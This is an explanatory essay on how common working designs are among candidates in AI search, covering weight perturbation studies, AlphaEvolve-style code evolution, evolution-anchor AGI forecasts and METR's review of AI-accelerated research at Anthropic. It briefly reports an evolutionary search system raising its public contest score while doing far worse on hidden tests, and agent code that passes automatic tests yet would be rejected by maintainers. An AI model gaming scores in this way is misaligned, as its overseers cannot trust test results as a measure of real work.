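The improved copies were mostly specialists. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. As a rough illustration, suppose a random change has a 60 per cent chance of doing no harm on each of seven tasks, and the effects are independent. Only about 3 per cent of changes would do no harm on all seven. If gains on one task come with losses on another, the share is smaller still. A high density of specialists is therefore weak evidence of a high density of models that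 are better all round.

Without pretraining, the same method achieved almost nothing at any model size, and it also failed on GPT-2, a small pretrained model. Gan and Isola's experiment with curves suggests that the variety of the training data matters too. A network trained only on straight lines continued a straight line almost perfectly, but random changes to it produced few other shapes, while changes to the network trained on many kinds of curve produced more.

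Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* that pretraining gives a model the ability to do a task, and that further training mostly switches this ability on. They left the weights of 18 language models unchanged and added a fixed list of numbers to the signals in each layer. They trained these numbers separately for each of 17 tasks and used the same numbers for every question within a task. Average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weights and can treat each question differently, reached 74.5 per cent. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the lists contained only about 40,000 numbers in total. Because the added numbers are the same for every question in a task, the original network alone must distinguish between questions.

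Gröger and colleagues also tested when such abilities appear, using saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose first stage of pretraining covered nearly four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After nine billion tokens, the fixed addition could already raise accuracy at classifying texts from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions, it did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. So after pretraining, a search only has to find a small push towards something the network can already do, rather than weights that can do the task at all. For some tasks, a push in a random direction is good enough.

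Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search with 300 changes per model, kept the 20 that scored best and tested these again on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 beat the original model in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. They then tried nine simpler behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or repeating the input. For each behaviour, they had measured how far they could alter the trained push before it lost half of its effect. Solutions were dense only where the push could be imprecise, with random search finding an improvement in 17 per cent of cases where this margin was widest and in none where it was narrowest.

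### Better weights or better voting

Gan and Isola also used their random changes to build a practical method. They made up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, scored each on 200 examples and answered each new question by a vote among the best 50. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat the standard methods of further training. Some of the gain was superficial. For a model with three billion weights tested on GSM8K, about 19 percentage points of the gain came from giving the answer in the required format and about 12 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

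In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains without changing the weights. At each step, a language model scores every token it could write next, and in these tests it picks the one with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each token's score. Each "copy" of the model had its own set of random numbers, which it kept for every question. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. The same number of copies with randomly altered weights reached 74.7 per cent.

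In a larger comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better for three of the other six. A vote among ordinary varied answers from the same model reached 77.7 per cent on the competition problems, even without selecting the best copies. Dufour and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from producing varied answers, discarding unreliable copies and voting. Selection mattered more for weaker models, but it didn't always make them better at the task. On a chemistry test, one weak model improved largely by giving the most common answer 76 per cent of the time, and it still scored lower than it would have by always giving that answer.

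This undermines the practical method more than it does the count of improved copies, because the count involves no voting and many of the altered copies did score higher. But a small change to the weights works mainly by shifting the scores of possible next tokens. In one model, a simple linear calculation of those shifts reproduced about 90 per cent of the cases in which altering the weights changed the chosen token. Many of the "experts" near a pretrained model may therefore be the same network with slightly different word choices. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out more interesting structure nearby, and they tested language models only up to seven billion weights.

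### Programs that language models propose

If random changes work well around a pretrained model, one can also use the model itself to propose candidates. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this for computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A person writes instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and gives it a score.
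2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system adds the best working programs to the database and starts again from step 2.

To keep the programs from becoming too alike, the system can maintain several separate populations or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so everything learned during the search is in the database. In the mathematical work that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, most of the programs were themselves search procedures. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run,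 proposed a way of searching, and the resulting program then tested many mathematical objects using little compute.

Later systems change particular steps. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds a search of the scientific literature before step 3, because a lack of good ideas can limit progress. It also adds a second model that fixes errors in the code. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the language model also controls how the search is run, which people had fixed in advance in earlier systems.

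Google DeepMind reported that on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. These success rates are for whole runs, each with many proposals. In ablations on two problems, AlphaEvolve did worse when the language model always started from the original program, and also when only a smaller model wrote the changes. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open system of the same type, similarly reported that none of the system's components was sufficient alone.

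The measured benefit of the evolutionary part varies between experiments. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the information and rewards that a learning system should receive to master a task. On two tasks in a simulated grid world, 30 independent proposals from a language model led to average success rates of 2.1 and 0.8 per cent, while the best evolved designs reached 97 and 76 per cent. On two robotics tasks, the averages were 21.5 and 10.9 per cent, against 55 and 67 per cent after evolution. Comparing an average with a best result favours evolution, but even the best of the 30 proposals did far worse than the evolved designs on every task.

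*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. One of its baselines samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of their scores. Both were competitive with more elaborate systems. The difference may lie in the tasks, since a search has to build on partial successes when good programs are rare among a model's first proposals, but gains little from selecting by score when they are common.

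In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems that perform such searches, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 rounds of proposals per run. The most common kind of change adjusted a number in the code. Changing the program's structure or adding an outside library was more likely to raise the score but much rarer. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

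They also tested how much of the progress on the mathematical tasks came from adjusting numbers, by taking single programs from the middle of a run and letting a standard optimiser tune the numbers in each, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program of the entire run, so the second half of the search had added little beyond what this tuning could achieve.

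Another experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues comes closer to measuring density. For each of 36 programs that had set a new record in their run, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. Typically, all ten replies were working programs and none was identical to the record-setting one, but they reached only about 76 per cent of its score. With these prompts, working programs are very common and fairly good ones are common, while ones that equal the record seem to be much rarer.

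These comparisons all keep the language model and vary the search around it, so none of them measures how much better its proposals are than random changes. The sorting programs give a rough idea of the difference. Stimpson had to draw about 31 million random programs in his hardest language to find one that worked, while a current language model writes a correct sorting program nearly every time someone asks. But sorting programs are very common in its training data. The model's advantage must be smaller for programs unlike any that people have written, and nobody has measured it for those.

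### Narrow tasks and prepared spaces

All of these measurements concern narrow tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a list is in order, and even the hardest mathematical tasks came with an evaluator. Nothing comparable exists for general intelligence. Test scores can also mislead a search. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the systems had access only to a public score, but hidden tests decided the contest. One system improved its public score on a problem while losing about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests.

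People who already knew working designs built most of the spaces, not only those for architectures. Stimpson knew how to write a sorting program before he chose his statements, and Spiro's ablations start from published systems. Real and colleagues tried hardest to avoid building in such knowledge and found the lowest density, but even they chose the basic operations and the overall form of the programs.

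This makes it risky to extrapolate from any of these densities. A sorting program takes 3 statements in Stimpson's easiest language and 12 in the hardest, and the density with two variables is about 40,000 times lower in the hardest, a little more than a threefold drop for each extra statement. If that trend continued, only about one random program in 10^510 would do a job that takes 1,000 statements. But a better set of statements would change that figure completely, and nobody yet knows which statements to include for general intelligence.

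## What density implies for AI forecasts

Nobody has measured how common general intelligence is among the designs that engineers could try, yet every forecast of when they will build it has to assume something about this. The assumption enters through the number of trials. If one trial takes an amount of computing c and succeeds with probability δ, a blind search takes on average

expected computing = c × 1/δ.

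Forecasters usually measure computing in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the training of GPT-3 in 2020 at about 10^23 operations. Alexander also cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, according to which the computing available for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a leading run in 2026 would use about 2 × 10^26 operations. If one full-scale trial in a million worked, a blind search would need about a million such runs, or 2 × 10^32 operations.

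At the same rate of growth, single runs would be using that much computing in about 11 years. Each tenfold fall in density adds 1.8 years. Misjudging density by a factor of a thousand therefore shifts the forecast date by only five or six years, as long as the growth lasts. With a density of 1 in 10^1000, the wait would be about 1,800 years, and nobody expects computing to grow for that long.

### Cheaper trials and fewer of them

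Laboratories can test most ideas on a small scale first. Suppose they run a million candidates at a thousandth of full scale, and this test rejects 99.9 per cent of the failures and none of the solutions. The small tests use as much compute as 1,000 full runs and leave about 1,000 candidates for full-scale trials, so the total falls from a million full runs to about 2,000. Adding a smaller test first would reduce the total further. If runs at a hundred-thousandth of full scale removed 99 per cent of the candidates, and runs at a thousandth removed 99 per cent of the rest, the total would be about 120 full runs.

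These savings depend on solutions passing the small tests. If half of them fail, the laboratory needs twice as many candidates. If solutions work only at full scale, they will all fail the small tests.

Guided search reduces the number of trials but not the compute each one takes. If about one design in a million works, a blind guess is as likely to succeed as a guess at a 20-bit string. A hill climber that gets a point for each correct bit finds such a string in about 60 tries, and only about three years of growth in compute would supply enough for 60 of today's leading training runs. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how many trials engineers' actual search will take, and density alone determines that number only if the search is blind.

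### Rerunning evolution

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons alive at any one time. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, since the world's human population before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

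The computing power required to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run the simulation a billion times faster than real time. The total speed required is 10^25 neurons × the operations per second to simulate one neuron in real time × 10^9.

| Model of a neuron | Operations a second for each neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total operations |
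|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified further, treating groups of neurons together | 1 at the least | 10^34 a second | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 a second | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 a second | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments | up to 12 billion | 10^44 a second | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. Their least demanding models use two or three orders of magnitude fewer operations than the very simple one, which leaves at least one operation a second for each neuron. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. They don't show their working, but subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice would give their figure.

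The corrected figure also fits better with their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest computer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations a second, and they estimated that computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would just about reach 10^31 operations a second in a century, and would take about 120 years to reach 10^34.

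The error matters less than the uncertainty about shortcuts. Shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5 to 25 orders of magnitude, which makes the corrected range 10^9 to 10^39 operations a second. An ordinary phone exceeds the lower figure, and the higher one is far beyond any planned computer.

The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and programs often develop in very simple worlds. Such an environment would take less computation, but someone has to be able to design it, which is hard if Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is right.

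### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, included a similar estimate in an influential draft report. She asked how much computing it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared several biological benchmarks, or anchors. The evolution anchor is the amount of computing that all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

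*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere 2022) quotes her calculation. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs some 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at once. Together they performed 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 over the whole period. Alexander's retrospective gives 10^45, which does not match this derivation. Cotra's result is close to the 3 × 10^41 in the table for the neurons that take the least computation to simulate, although she counted worms and Shulman and Bostrom counted insects.

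Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent. It assumes that engineers' designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Engineers can aim at intelligence and natural selection did not, so she treated 10^41 operations as something like an upper bound. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but defends it as useful for setting limits. If computing kept growing 3.6-fold a year, a single training run would reach 10^41 operations in about 26 years, so even this pessimistic figure would put AGI within the century.

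Sempere objects that the bound leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, requires simulating the board as well as the network, and neurons similarly need something to respond to. He estimates that running the game Minecraft takes about 500 billion operations a second. At that rate, if about 50 million worms shared each copy of the game, simulating the environment would take as much computation as simulating the nervous systems. If each worm needed its own copy, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 operations. Sempere doesn't claim to know how detailed the environment must be, and he thinks most readers should change their forecasts only slightly.

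In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's criticism but found it hard to make progress. They instead took the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 operations, slightly below Cotra's figure. But all the sunlight that reached the Earth in a billion years, converted at a brain's efficiency, would yield around 10^47 operations, so their bounds must depend on further assumptions about how much of that energy counts. The bounds also don't resolve Sempere's criticism, because simulating a physical process on a computer can take far more energy than the process itself.

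### Luck and speed-ups

Even if 10^41 were exactly what evolution used on Earth, it would be the cost of one successful attempt. If most planets with early animals never produced human-level intelligence, someone who reran evolution would have to expect many failures. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which built a computer model of the disagreements behind AI forecasts, therefore revised the anchor to

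(computing in brains + computing for surroundings) × luck ÷ speed-up.

The luck factor is roughly the number of Earth-like planets that develop something as intelligent as an early jellyfish for each one that develops a technological species. Luck before the first neurons doesn't count, because the estimate starts with them. The factor is 1 if no hard step came after the first neurons. It is also 1 if the only luck was in the Earth's environment, presumably because engineers could reproduce that environment on purpose.

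The speed-up is the product of three savings. Engineers could use smaller populations, since the number of worms on Earth depends on how many the planet can feed, not on how many the search requires. They could use fewer generations by selecting for intelligence from the start. They could also shorten each trial, because a simulated animal might need only a brief test instead of a whole lifetime. These savings interact, since a smaller population may take more generations to produce the same improvement.

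Suppose the luck factor is 1,000, and engineers need only a thousandth of the population, a hundredth of the generations and a tenth of the time per creature. Ignoring the computation for simulating the environment, the search would take 10^41 × 10^3 ÷ 10^6, or 10^38 operations. If the luck factor were 10^1000, no speed-up would help. The abilities of octopuses and crows make a huge luck factor less likely for the evolution from worm-level to crow-level intelligence. A hard step after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is also improbable, because the split was only 6 million years ago. If there was such a step, though, we couldn't tell from the timing how hard it was.

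The same model relates the evolution anchor to deep learning. Gradient descent should need less computation than natural selection, but it may get stuck where evolution did not. Someone who thinks current methods will never reach AGI can express this view as a large penalty for getting stuck or a large luck factor.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation evolution used is weak evidence about how engineers will succeed, because they won't search the way evolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a paradigm change too large to treat as a steady gain in efficiency, like the change that let people build an aeroplane in 1920 when they could not in 1900.

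His objection is strong against the evolution anchor as an estimate, because density depends on how one draws candidates. A report on the brain from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) concludes that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match it, given the right software, which "may be very hard to create". At that rate, the first 30 years of a human life take about 10^24 operations, and leading training runs already use about 200 times as many. Evolution's total is 10^17 times the total for one such life. How much of that gap engineers have to cross depends on how much they already know about what to build, and counting the worms in evolution's total doesn't measure that knowledge.

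Such forecasts have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Their predictions looked far too early for a long time, but no longer do.

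Alexander replies to Yudkowsky that no paradigm shift has come yet, and that growth in computing and steady improvements in efficiency have mostly predicted progress well. But he agrees that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AGI before 2050. Yudkowsky reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or people would find something better in the meantime. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* maintains that the criticism of the method stands, because the computing AGI requires is the hardest thing to estimate and Cotra got it seriously wrong.

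That verdict seems about right on the forecast but too harsh on the anchors. Alexander finds that Cotra's result barely changes if one drops every anchor except the one based on a human brain that can plan over hours or days. So her date depended little on what she assumed about evolution. The evolution anchor mainly affected the late end of her range, where luck and unsimulated surroundings could move the anchor by many orders of magnitude.

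### How the forecasts changed

Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. Alexander traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which is how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed had halved about every 16 months, and assumed that progress towards a transformative system would be slower. Her model had methods improving by about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's figure is about 200 per cent. Tom Davidson's extended version of her model, published in 2023, gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch's, the date moved to 2030.

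This error is evidence about density, because researchers find better algorithms by searching the space of designs. Six years of progress would reduce the computing needed about fivefold at 30 per cent a year, and about 700-fold at 200 per cent. Improvements close to existing designs were evidently more common or easier to reach than Cotra had assumed, though the growing number of people looking for them also helped. A forecast that uses the faster rate already includes this progress, so shortening it again because solutions are dense would count the same evidence twice.

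By 2022 Cotra had moved her own date to about 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she reported that her January 2026 predictions about AI programming already seemed much too cautious by March. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published in November, Cotra (2026) says that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This conditional claim is based on a trend, not on a new calculation of how much computing evolution used.

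### Few changes of design, many new abilities

Alexander counts only two clear breaks in the trends behind modern AI. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, and reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributes it to reasoning models. Engineers therefore needed very few changes of architecture to produce the abilities that AI systems have gained since 2020. That they did not have to search through a vast number of unrelated designs counts against the view that useful designs are isolated from one another.

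AI progress up to late 2026 doesn't prove that developers have found general intelligence, or that it lies close to their present designs. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be near those designs or far from them. If the progress had a 90 per cent chance of happening in the first case and a 30 per cent chance in the second, it should raise their probability that AGI is near from 50 to 75 per cent. Someone like Benson-Tilsen, who thinks models can absorb a great deal of human writing without having the core of intelligence, might put the second chance at 70 per cent, and the same progress would then raise the probability only to 56 per cent.

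People can therefore agree about everything the systems have done and still disagree about density. The most useful evidence would be abilities that a system is unlikely to have without general intelligence, but these are often hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

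### Company figures and outside tests

AI systems now do part of the search themselves, and AI companies report large gains in output as a result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, according to research notes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

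METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found a much smaller effect on the company's overall progress. Scores on a set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess for the overall speed-up as a factor of 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and says that METR attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

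The two sets of figures may both be right. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast. But people are also poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) reports that software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks with AI tools in early 2025. In a later trial, some of the same developers were 18 per cent faster with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited developers were 4 per cent faster, which could easily be chance. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the later trial left out some of the developers and tasks that benefit most. It also found that software maintainers would reject about half of the code by AI agents that passes a standard set of automatic tests.

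These trials tested older models on other people's projects, so they don't contradict the later findings about Anthropic, but they do show how far output, test scores and useful work can diverge. Outsiders also have to take much of the Anthropic study's result on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark index was also Anthropic's own version of one by Epoch. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looks only at publicly released models can still argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed.

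If METR is right, Anthropic's search for better designs has sped up considerably. This could be because AI makes more trials possible, because it chooses better ones, or because improvements have become easier to find. Only the last would show that this part of the space is denser than people thought. Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks some of the recent progress did come from improvements becoming easier to find, and gives training by trial and error on checkable tasks as an example.

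### When automated research helps most

*When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' summary of a July 2025 workshop, reports that some observers expect AI's growing part in research to lead to fully automated research, while others regard the same tools as an ordinary extension of existing software. The disagreement matters most if the number of trials limits progress.

Suppose a laboratory's staff can program and analyse 1,000 ideas a year, and it has enough computing to test 4,000. If AI makes the staff ten times as fast, the laboratory can test 4,000 ideas a year, the most its computing allows. At a density of one working design in ten ideas, the laboratory would find one within days even without AI. At one in 1,000, AI cuts the average wait from a year to three months; at one in a million, from 1,000 years to 250; and at one in 10^12, from a billion years to 250 million.

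Extra trials therefore change the forecast most in a middle range of densities, where people would eventually succeed but only after many years. Automated researchers can widen that range by proposing better candidates. At an original density of one in a million, the wait would fall from 250 years to two and a half if their ideas were 100 times as likely to work as the staff's. Language models already propose useful changes to programs, but Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about whether they can do this for a kind of design that nobody has thought of.

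Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software may be improving fast enough for automated research to keep accelerating even with fixed computing power. It estimates that software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. Better AI could then do enough more research to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements, and far more advanced systems might follow within months. The paper also lists fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles.

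Davidson thinks the rough doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of that worry, since extra research labour has evidently helped. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing for experiments will slow progress later. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how far into the future this finding applies. Davidson adds that much algorithmic progress may depend on methods that help only at larger scales. In that case, a laboratory with enough computing for ten full-scale runs a year could try only ten such methods a year, however many automated researchers it had.
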